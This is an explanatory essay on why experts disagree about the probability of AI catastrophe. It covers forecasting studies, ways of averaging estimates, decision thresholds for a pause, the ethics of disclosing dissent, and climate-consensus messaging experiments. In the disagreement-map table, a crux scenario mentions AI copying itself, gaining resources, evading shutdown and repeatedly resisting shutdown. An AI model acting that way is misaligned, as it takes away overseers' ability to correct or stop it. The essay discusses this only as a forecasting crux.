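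The answers to some questions would widen the disagreement. The concerned group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, and the median sceptic's would not change. Both groups thought the researchers were unlikely to do so, and therefore expected to disagree more by 2030. The sceptics' top question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and each group would follow its own experts much more readily than the other's.

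Several popular topics of public debate were useless as cruxes. Neither faster American economic growth nor mandatory testing of AI models before release would have changed either group's median estimate.

These scores are rough. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about deadly incidents, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the incidents occurred was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, it was 17%, perhaps because some had thought of how governments might respond. A reporter could safely say which kinds of evidence each group cares about, but not how much a particular event would change experts' estimates.

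### The longer run

Answering the best single question about the next few years would remove only about 5% of the disagreement, so the rest must lie elsewhere. Both groups expected powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, to arrive by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

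Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: human extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

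(Medians of separate answers need not add up to the median total.)

The last row, where the groups seem close to agreement, includes less extreme outcomes and also extends the period to a thousand years. The first change alone cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates for this century from about 170 to under 5, but widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 27. The longer period then narrows the gap to 10 points. So the sceptics expect serious trouble from AI, but mostly later and mostly short of extinction. They thought killing every human would be very difficult, and they trusted societies to react to early signs of danger.

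These forecasts reflected a difference in general outlook. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They said a long series of things would have to go wrong to cause extinction. The concerned participants pointed to what happened to other species when humans arrived, and argued that humanity would survive only if many things went right.

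Some invented numbers show how much this choice matters. If catastrophe needs five independent steps, each with a 30% chance, its probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival needs five independent safeguards to hold, each with a 95% chance, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These results are close to the two groups' medians, yet neither relies on an extreme assumption about any single step or safeguard.

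Nobody has measured how much of the gap comes from worldview and how much from specific expectations about the next century. The remaining 95% can't all be attributed to worldview, because participants never said what they would think if several cruxes came out the same way, and better questions may exist. A person who starts at 0.1% also can't expect to move far, whatever her worldview, because her possible future estimates have to average out at 0.1%.

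### Pace of progress or effects of progress

The typical expert and the typical superforecaster now roughly agree on how fast AI will improve, a frequent subject of public argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that AGI, here meaning AI that outperforms most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The typical expert was very uncertain about the date, giving a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

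One study has directly compared disagreement about the pace of AI progress with disagreement about its effects, though for the economy and not for catastrophe. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. It described three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can write a decent literature review. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents estimated how likely each scenario was and what would happen to the American economy in each.

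This design makes it possible to split up the disagreement with a variance decomposition, a calculation of how much of the variation in a set of answers comes from each of several sources. The logic is easiest to follow with two invented economists and two scenarios:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if slow | Growth if rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 2% | 3% | 2.5% |
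| Ben | 70% | 2% | 6% | 4.8% |

1. Each overall forecast is an average of the two growth rates, weighted by the chance of each scenario. Ana and Ben differ by 2.3 percentage points.
2. Give Ana Ben's view of the pace but let her keep her own view of the effects. Her forecast rises to 2.7%, so pace alone accounts for 0.2 points.
3. Now give her Ben's view of the effects but let her keep her own view of the pace. Her forecast rises to 4%, so effects alone account for 1.5 points.
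4. The remaining 0.6 points arise because Ben is higher on both, and the two differences multiply.

Ana and Ben disagree mainly about what rapid progress would do. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern among real experts, whose disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less from different beliefs about the pace of development. Disagreement within each group was also larger than the differences between groups, so "economists versus the AI industry" would be a poor summary.

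One weakness of the finding is that the scenarios stop at 2030, while the long-run forecasts go to 2050. Two economists could agree about AI progress up to 2030 but disagree about how fast it will continue over the following twenty years, and that difference would look like a disagreement about AI's effects.

Most importantly for anyone reporting on p(doom), the study measured growth, employment and inequality but not extinction risk. Someone who expects AI to double economic growth may think catastrophe more or less likely as a result. In the adversarial collaboration, participants split almost evenly over whether explosive growth would be a good or a bad sign. The same method could work for catastrophe if a survey asked for p(doom) under each scenario.

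### Interviews about automated AI research

Interviews can reveal reasons that a questionnaire misses. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. They discussed AI that can do AI research and might then build AI that is better at it, in an accelerating loop.

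Twenty of the 25 experts named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because they thought it would speed up every other danger. Seventeen feared that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Seventeen also described a similar path to automation, from coding assistants to systems that carry out research on their own.

Experts can agree that a risk is severe and still disagree about whether it is likely. In 16 of the 25 interviews, researchers doubted that progress would become explosive, citing limits such as computing power. Since 20 of the 25 called the risk severe, at least 11 held both opinions. A headline such as "80% of leading researchers fear runaway AI" would leave out these doubts and how the interviewees were found. The team invited 182 people, many of whom had published on the topic or been recommended by other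 participants.

The sharpest split was between researchers at the leading companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research, and academics, who more often saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance.

Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched objections fail year after year. Academics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. One interviewee said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Forecasting records give company researchers some support on the pace of progress. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, but it happened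 in 2025.

Interviewees who shared a fear often rejected each other's remedies. They disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One objection was that the more precisely you define a threshold, the less it matches the danger you care about. Almost all favoured greater transparency. Interviewees also disagreed about whether companies would keep their best research systems to themselves. The abstract reports that 17 of the 25 expected this, but the results section reports that half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question did.

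### A sample disagreement map

The table below combines these findings into a small disagreement map. Entries marked "data" come from a study, and those marked "illustrative" are invented to complete the example. The choice of four positions is also illustrative, and one person could hold more than one.

| Position | Evidence that experts hold it | Crux | What would move them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 is very unlikely | Sceptics' final median of 0.12% in Rosenberg and colleagues (data) | Will AI show dangerous abilities in practice and not just in theory? (data) | Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. The median estimate rises from 0.1% to 1% (data) |
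| AI will remain a tool that people can switch off | 35% of the respondents to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* agreed that we can always turn AI off (data) | Will advanced AI develop drives of its own? (illustrative) | A widely used AI repeatedly resists shutdown (illustrative) |
| Automated AI research is a severe risk, but technical limits may slow it | At least 11 of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues (data) | Can AI tell good research ideas from bad ones? (data) | AI gets better at judging ideas in fields it did not train on (data, from one interview) |
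| Existential catastrophe by 2100 is a serious possibility | Concerned participants' final median of 20% in Rosenberg and colleagues (data) | Can anyone control the goals of an AI far more capable than humans? (data) | Most people who have studied the problem accept a theoretical solution. The median estimate falls from 25% to 2% (data) |

The second crux is only illustrative. Field found that beliefs about AI's drives correlate with beliefs about risk, but did not ask respondents whether changing their view of AI's drives would change their view of the risk.

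The last column is as informative about the disagreement as the estimates. A theoretical solution would nearly eliminate the concerned group's fears but would not change the median sceptic's estimate, because she never found the theoretical problem convincing.

We don't yet know how many AI researchers hold each position. The studies of experts' reasons used small, selected groups, and the large 2023 survey did not cover what would change people's estimates. A complete account would require asking the same people the questions from both the smaller studies and the survey.

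## What each summary keeps and loses, and when disagreement matters for a decision

Suppose ten experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. These estimates are invented, but they resemble real survey answers in having many low values and a long tail of high ones. A journalist could truthfully write that the typical expert says 5%, that the average estimate is 16.3%, that four in ten say 10% or more, or that estimates run from zero to 80%.

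The median would be 5% whether the four most worried experts all said 6% or all said 99%. High answers dominate the mean: the expert at 80% contributes 8 of its 16.3 points, and only three of the ten experts gave estimates above the mean. Readers told that "four in ten say 10% or more" learn how common serious worry is but not how high the estimates go, and lowering the cut-off to 5% changes the figure to "six in ten". The full range depends only on the lowest and highest estimates. The range of the middle six estimates, 1% to 20%, represents the group better but leaves out the 80% estimate.

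### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Some forecasters prefer a different average, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To pool ten estimates, multiply their odds together, take the tenth root, and convert the result back to a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × o₁₀)^(1/10)

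pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

An estimate of 0% has odds of zero, so one expert who gives it makes the whole product zero, whatever the other nine think. If that expert says 0.01% instead, the pooled probability is about 3.5%.

| Summary | Original estimates | 0% becomes 0.01% | 80% also becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 16.3% | 16.3% | 18.2% |
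| Geometric mean of odds | 0% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

Which average makes sense depends on why the experts disagree. An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends the ordinary mean for cases in which one expert has the right model, the others add no information, and you can't tell which expert is right. With ten experts, each has a one-in-ten chance of being right, so the overall probability of catastrophe is the average of their estimates.

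The essay also points out that geometric pooling can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.5%. The ordinary mean of the probabilities gives each event one third, for a total of 100%.

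Defenders of the geometric mean reply that extreme estimates can carry information that is lost in the ordinary mean. One reader of the essay imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem well worth buying. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million.

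The geometric mean also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose all ten experts (with the zero changed to 0.01%) agree that a new finding is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each expert's odds then double, and the geometric mean rises to 6.8% whether you pool the estimates before or after this update. The ordinary mean is 22% if you update the estimates and then average them, but 28% if you average them first and then update. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a version of geometric pooling, for experts who have judged the same evidence differently.

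Another reader reported that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, medians and averages of log odds had consistently been more accurate than averages of probabilities on single yes-or-no questions. That is a good reason to prefer them for similar questions, but a weaker reason to prefer them for extinction, where nobody can check whether the people giving extreme answers are better informed. A single careless zero would also bring the average based on log odds down to zero, whatever the other nine estimates were.

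Both averages always fall between the lowest and highest estimates, although the right answer may not. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will occur. Suppose they have independent evidence, and the remaining 85% and 80% represent certainty that it won't occur. Under Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine independent evidence, each expert's reasons for doubt reinforce the other's:

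(0.15 × 0.2) / (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.8) ≈ 4%

If the remainders represent ignorance instead, there is no evidence against catastrophe, and the combined Belief in it is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%. If the two have read the same articles and neither remainder includes any ignorance, logarithmic pooling gives about 17%. A reporter who has only the two percentages can't tell which case applies.

### The action threshold

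For some decisions, the choice of average makes no difference. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L and has probability p if nobody takes a certain precaution. The precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the expected loss.

1. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL.
2. With it, the expected total is C + (1 − r)pL.
3. The precaution is worth taking when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to p > C/(rL).

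The right-hand side is the action threshold. If L is 400 units and r is one half, a programme of safety tests that costs 1 unit has a threshold of 1/200, or 0.5%, and a long pause in AI development that costs 30 units has a threshold of 30/200, or 15%.

Eight of the ten experts give estimates above the 0.5% threshold, so they would favour the tests. The median and mean are also far above it. The experts largely agree on whether to test even though their risk estimates differ widely, and a reporter who left out that agreement would mislead readers about the debate.

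Three experts give estimates above the 15% threshold for a pause, and seven give estimates below it. Pausing would be justified if the decision were based on the mean of 16.3%, but not if it were based on the median of 5%.

The conflict arises because the median works like a majority vote, in which an expert just below the threshold counts as much as one far below it. The mean also reflects how much each expert thinks is at stake. The expert at 80% believes the pause would prevent 160 units of expected loss and cause 30, for a net gain of 130. The expert at 0% thinks it would cause the same 30 and prevent nothing. Averaged across all ten experts, the pause has a net gain of 2.6 units. Without the expert at 80%, the mean falls to 9.2% and the pause is no longer worthwhile, so the decision depends on whether one person belongs on the panel, which a reader could not tell from the median or the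 mean.

Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Such a statement leaves out the overall chance of catastrophe. If each of the ten estimates is equally likely to be right, there is a 60% chance that the true risk is 5% or less, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 16.3% because the high estimates raise the average. Both figures are correct, but someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution needs the overall chance.

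The formula assumes that money, lives and freedom can be measured on one scale. It also treats a 1% chance of losing 400 units as being as bad as a certain loss of 4, although many people would accept a certain loss of more than 4 to avoid that risk. It leaves out side effects, such as any delay a pause might cause to medical advances, unless C includes them.

Experts may also disagree about C, L and r. If the pause removes only a tenth of the expected loss, its threshold rises from 15% to 75%. If it removes a twentieth, the threshold is 150%, so even someone certain of catastrophe should reject the pause. And if a more reckless developer takes the lead because of the pause, r is negative and no probability of catastrophe can justify pausing. Two experts can therefore favour opposite policies even if they give the same p(doom) and want to prevent the same disaster.

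### When the experts hold different models

Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that averaging the judgments of experts who hold different models can hide what matters. He was writing about climate change, but the same problem can easily arise with the imaginary pause.

One expert puts the risk at 40% and thinks a pause would be useless, because nobody will ever learn to control superhuman AI. Another puts it at 1% and thinks a pause would remove 80% of that risk, because the main danger is a rushed release. On average, they put the risk at 20.5% and the share a pause would remove at 40%. Multiplying these by the loss of 400 units gives a benefit of 32.8, which is more than the pause's cost of 30, so a decision based on the averages would favor the pause. But the first expert expects no benefit from a pause and the second expects only 0.01 × 0.8 ×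 400 = 3.2 units, so both would reject it.

An obvious reply to Keith is that a decision-maker has to weigh the experts somehow. Clemen and Winkler (1999), who review methods for combining experts' judgments in risk analysis, say the reason to consult several experts is to get as much information as possible, especially when hard data are scarce. Even a decision-maker who refuses to combine the experts' views weighs them implicitly by choosing. Suppose the two experts agreed that a pause would halve the risk, which would return its threshold to 15%. Anyone who then rejected the pause would in effect be giving the 40% expert less than 36% of the weight.

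The two positions are compatible if a decision-maker first works out what each policy would achieve according to each expert's whole model, and only then decides how much to trust each expert. For the first pair of experts, this shows that neither supports the pause. This method requires knowing what each expert believes about the remedy as well as the risk, and most surveys of p(doom) don't include questions about the remedy.

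### The case for waiting

Disagreement can also be a reason to delay an expensive decision. Suppose a government thinks the risk is equally likely to be 30% or 2%, and research will soon show which is right. As before, the pause costs 30 and halves the expected loss, with L = 400.

| Plan | Total if the risk is 30% | Total if the risk is 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 120 | 8 | 64 |
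| Pause now | 90 | 34 | 62 |
| Find out, then decide | 90 | 8 | 49 |

Pausing now is slightly better than never pausing, but finding out first is much better than either. If delay would weaken the pause so much that it removed less than about 28% of the expected loss, instead of 50%, pausing now is better than waiting.

Waiting also helps only if the answer arrives in time. Participants in the adversarial collaboration expected that answering the most useful single question about the years to 2030 would remove only about 5% of their disagreement. That gives someone who expects catastrophe within a decade little reason to wait, though waiting is less risky for someone who thinks it is a century away. But even experts who disagree about a pause can agree to fund research that might show whether one is needed.

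### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

All these calculations assume that the experts' estimates are reliable enough to use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) dispute this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Their argument starts from political legitimacy. If a government restricts the open release of AI models, it owes the people who would have benefited a stronger justification than a forecaster's guess.

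Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because they have records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution instead, but we can't infer from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing records. No asteroid has destroyed civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin global agriculture. Nobody has an equally reliable model of technological progress and government.

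That leaves the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is little reason to trust it on very rare events, because ordinary records reveal almost nothing about skill with them. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even for a one-in-a-million risk. To be 95% sure that F's record would look better, you would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, two common scoring rules.

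These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, most of which have nothing to do with rare events. If both answered the same ones, about a hundred thousand questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. So researchers could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks by testing for it specifically. But they still couldn't show that skill at forecasting bank failures or volcanic eruptions carries over to AI, so the missing reference class is the more serious problem.

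Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) can signal commitment in the AI safety community. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for justifying a restriction, but it can't show that the estimates are too high on balance.

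The main reply is Katja Grace's point in the AI Impacts document that every AI policy already depends on somebody's guess. The threshold formula supports this, since rejecting the pause, given the values assumed above, means acting as if the risk were below 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor are also guessing when they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which amounts to saying that r is negative. One reader objected that people who distrust forecasts this much can't be confident about that either. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

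Even if some guess is unavoidable, a survey may not provide a good one. Grace argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever has to decide. She concedes that the experts differ so widely that each must be fairly inaccurate on average. Pooling their guesses helps if some are too high and others too low, because the errors partly cancel. Shendruk denies that it helps here, saying that it turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Asking more experts also won't remove a bias that most of them share.

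The further an estimate is from the threshold, the less reliable it has to be. The median of 5% is ten times the threshold for the safety tests, so the tests would still be worthwhile even if the typical expert had exaggerated the risk ninefold. An error of a few percentage points in the mean, however, would reverse the decision about the pause. The objection is therefore strong when p(doom) is used to justify an expensive measure like the pause, but weak when it is used to justify a cheap one like the tests. Grace herself says the forecasts are a stronger reason for urgent, more careful analysis than for action based on the exact figures.

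Her reply doesn't refute the point about legitimacy, since citizens can demand reasons for a costly restriction even if inaction is also risky. But people who fear a catastrophe could similarly demand reasons from a government that lets companies expose them to that risk.

A separate difficulty is that the threshold C/(rL) shrinks towards zero as L grows. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any precaution with the slightest chance of working is worth any finite price. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this conclusion with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Large finite losses have a milder version of the same effect. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The arithmetic is right, but nobody has a better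 basis for estimating the 0.1% than for estimating p(doom).

It is also unclear which human efforts to prevent catastrophe a p(doom) estimate takes into account. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that an asteroid is less likely to kill everyone if we count our ability to deflect it, but that it would be absurd to abandon deflection because the risk was now low. The threshold formula therefore needs the probability of catastrophe without the precaution. That baseline is clear for asteroids but not for AI, because companies normally work on controlling their products to make them useful. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, but a survey could reduce the problem by asking for p(doom) both with and without a specified policy.

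A bare number can mean different things to different people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their p(doom) were about a thousand times lower.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

Most people can't judge whether an expert who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1% has a better argument than one who puts it at 40%. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) compares people in this position to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

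Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence for choosing between rival experts: how well they argue and answer objections, how many other experts agree with them, what independent authorities think of their competence, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before. Readers can use some of these to judge experts on AI. They can see whether a sceptic ever addresses the strongest case for concern, or whether a company benefits from its employee's warning. Track records on the pace of AI progress are also available, but they are weak evidence of who is right about extinction.

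Counting experts is harder. Goldman warns against simply going "by the numbers", because experts who merely repeat one another add no further evidence. If the experts at 20%, 40% and 80% all got their views from the same book, they should not count as three independent warnings. Nor should sceptics count separately if they all rely on the failure of past predictions of doom. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but rejects Goldman's general principle that opinions must be independent to add weight. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how forecasters could become less independent over time. Once a tournament publishes its median, later forecasters may start from that number, and their estimates could converge without new evidence.

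Goldman defines an expert as someone who knows many truths about a subject, not just more than most people do, and can use them to answer new questions correctly. Many AI researchers meet this standard for machine learning, but perhaps nobody meets it for human extinction. If so, the public is choosing between people who are experts only on related subjects. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and argues for giving up the search for ways for novices to settle such disputes.

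Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She argues that citizens don't need to assess the science itself if they can tell which scientists are trustworthy and whether those scientists agree. She thinks anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily do this for global warming.

Her method works less well when trustworthy experts disagree. A citizen who applied it to p(doom) could screen out the dishonest and the unqualified and still be left with estimates from below 1% to above 50%. The method may work for narrower questions on which most of the researchers surveyed agree, such as whether AI safety research deserves more priority.

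Few people do even this much checking. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, notes that we rarely judge experts on our own and instead depend on "trust proxies", such as a newspaper, an elected representative or a campaign group that has studied the matter for us. During the AIDS crisis, ACT UP activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and many people affected by the disease could rely on the activists' judgement. Moore suggests that randomly chosen citizens with time to study a question could play a similar role. People still have to choose which proxies to trust, but they can judge whether a group shares their interests more easily than whether superhuman AI would resist shutdown.

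### Whether communicators must disclose dissent

An official who had seen all ten estimates might want to announce only that "experts put the risk at 5%". Stephen John's *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) offers a possible defence of doing so. Using climate science as his example, John denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent.

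His argument, as Moore explains it, starts from the idea that people accept a scientific claim if they think it meets scientific standards and the institutions behind it are working properly. But many have a mistaken picture of how good science works. When private emails between climate scientists became public in 2009, readers saw one scientist refusing to share data and promising to keep papers out of an official report. Many took this as proof of corruption, although the investigations found none, so openness led them to reject well-supported science.

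Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, summarises John's parallel argument about honesty. John argues that audiences may take an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence, and that governments may fail to act. He therefore allows experts to "well-lead" the public, for example by giving a falsely precise figure, if that brings people to a belief they ought to hold. He does not allow "wishful speaking", the communicator's equivalent of wishful thinking.

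Moore objects that well-leading works only while nobody notices it, and only if the audience already trusts the experts. In the hard cases the audience is already suspicious, and discovering the practice would confirm its suspicion. Experts can also be badly wrong about what the public can handle. In a 1961 survey that Moore cites, 90% of doctors said they would not tell patients that they had cancer, partly because of unsubstantiated fears of suicide. Moore also argues that distrust is useful because it leads to scrutiny and safeguards that make experts behave better. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, likewise rejects John's position, which he classes as epistemic paternalism, meaning control over what people learn in order to improve their beliefs.

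Figdor adds that scientific bodies compete with companies, campaign groups and media outlets for the public's belief, and people defer to whichever they rank highest. This competition is intense for AI. If an official body conceals the experts whose estimates are 40% and 80%, somebody else will quote them, and readers may then wonder what else it left out.

John's defence may work for climate change, but it is hard to extend to p(doom). Well-leading assumes that the communicator knows which belief is well supported and hides only the complications that would distract people from it. When experts' estimates range from 0% to 80%, the disagreement is part of what there is to know. An official who hides the high estimates to prevent panic, or the low ones to win support for a treaty, is choosing a conclusion for the public that the evidence doesn't establish.

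A duty to disclose dissent doesn't require publishing every email or estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor ask only that forecasts come with a clear explanation of their process and evidence. Lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting dissent, which can fit in one sentence: "Six of the ten experts put the risk at 5% or less, but three put it at 20% or more."

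## Experiments on telling people that experts agree

An official who hides dissent is relying on a simple message about expert opinion to change what the public believes. Researchers have often tested the simplest such message, usually by telling people that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening.

### The gateway belief model

The gateway belief model is the leading account of how this message works. In this model, the message changes what people think scientists believe. That changes their own beliefs and how much they worry, which in turn changes how much action they want. Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because the later changes all depend on it.

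van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Ten groups read different versions of the 97% message, including a pie chart and some metaphors, while an eleventh read unrelated news. Everyone answered the same questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100. The estimated steps were:

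1. The message raised people's estimate of the share of climate scientists who agree by 12.8 points.
2. Each extra point of perceived consensus went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it, and 0.07 points more worry. For a rise of 12.8 points, that makes about 1.5, 1.9 and 0.9 points. The stronger beliefs added a further 0.4 points of worry, for a total of 1.3.
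3. Each point of either belief went with 0.08 points more support for action, and each point of worry with 0.19. Together that comes to about 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.25, or half a point.

The gain therefore shrinks from nearly 13 points at the first step to half a point at the last. Even that half point doesn't measure support for any particular policy, because the question was only whether people should be doing more or less to reduce climate change.

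### The dispute over the later steps

Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalysed the data and accepted only the first step. After the message, the treated groups and the control group differed by 1.3 to 2.6 points on the two beliefs, on worry and on support for action, and chance could easily have produced any of these gaps. Kahan also pointed out that the published averages for these four outcomes had mixed people who saw the message with people who didn't.

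His deeper objection was to the mediation analysis behind the later steps. This analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case perceived consensus. The researchers randomly assigned who read the message, but not how much each person's estimate of the consensus rose. A participant eager to please the researchers might push every slider upwards, so that her perceived consensus and her worry rose together without one causing the other.

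van der Linden and colleagues (2017), in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, replied that Kahan should have compared how much each person changed, which is a more sensitive test than comparing final answers. By that test, the message did increase worry and the belief that humans cause climate change. The effects on support for action and on the belief that climate change is happening were still not significant by the usual two-sided standard. They blamed the lopsided design, with 989 people in the message groups and only 115 in the control group. They also argued that an indirect effect can be real even when the overall effect is too small to detect.

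They are right that Kahan's null result is weak evidence. His comparison of support for action had a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it had almost no chance of detecting an effect of half a point. But the reply doesn't solve the problem of the eager participant. Measuring changes in people's answers removes stable differences between them, but some people may still move every slider more readily than others.

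van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, dealt with the lopsided design by repeating the experiment with 6,301 Americans, half of them in the control group. To disguise its purpose, they mixed in questions about drunk driving and the Apple Watch. This time all five outcomes rose significantly more among people who saw the message. The control group's answers also rose a little, most of all on worry, which increased by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale without any message and by 0.28 with one.

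The replication shows that the message can shift beliefs, worry and support for action, but it can't establish that the message does so by raising perceived consensus. The evidence for that link still depends on whose estimates of the consensus happened to change, which the experiment didn't assign at random.

### Twenty-seven countries

Most of this evidence came from the United States until *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) recruited 10,527 people on six continents. The study randomly assigned participants to a control message, the classic 97% message, or an updated version adding that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. It used convenience samples, ranging from 9 people in Lebanon to 634 in Germany, and 68% of participants had a university degree.

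The results are in units of Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If d is 0.10 and you pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the message will have the higher score about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

The American replication's effects look much larger because van der Linden and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of the *changes* in people's answers, which is smaller than that of the answers themselves. The third column below repeats the calculation with the standard deviation of the answers.

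| Outcome | US replication, as published | US replication, recalculated | 27 countries, classic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

On the same scale, the two experiments' results are nearly the same for every step after the first. Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence against any direct effect on support for action, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.08. That interval includes the recalculated American figure, so the true effect may be zero or tiny.

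The updated message had no added effect on worry, support for action or the belief that climate change is a crisis. Participants had guessed on average that about 84% of experts call it a crisis, close to the true figure of 88%, so they had little to correct. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% agreement may leave too much dissent to be convincing.

Earlier experiments fit this pattern. Većkalov and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One, which also covered vaccination and genetically modified food, found an effect of 0.56 on perceived consensus but only about 0.1 on personal beliefs and worry. The other found that messages about climate change, including consensus messages, had no effect on support for public action.

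*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), a newer meta-analysis, pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants and found, in contrast, that consensus messages do increase support. It traced the effect through the model's own steps, so the result depends on the assumption that Kahan disputes. This method also has more power to detect a very small effect than a direct comparison of the groups.

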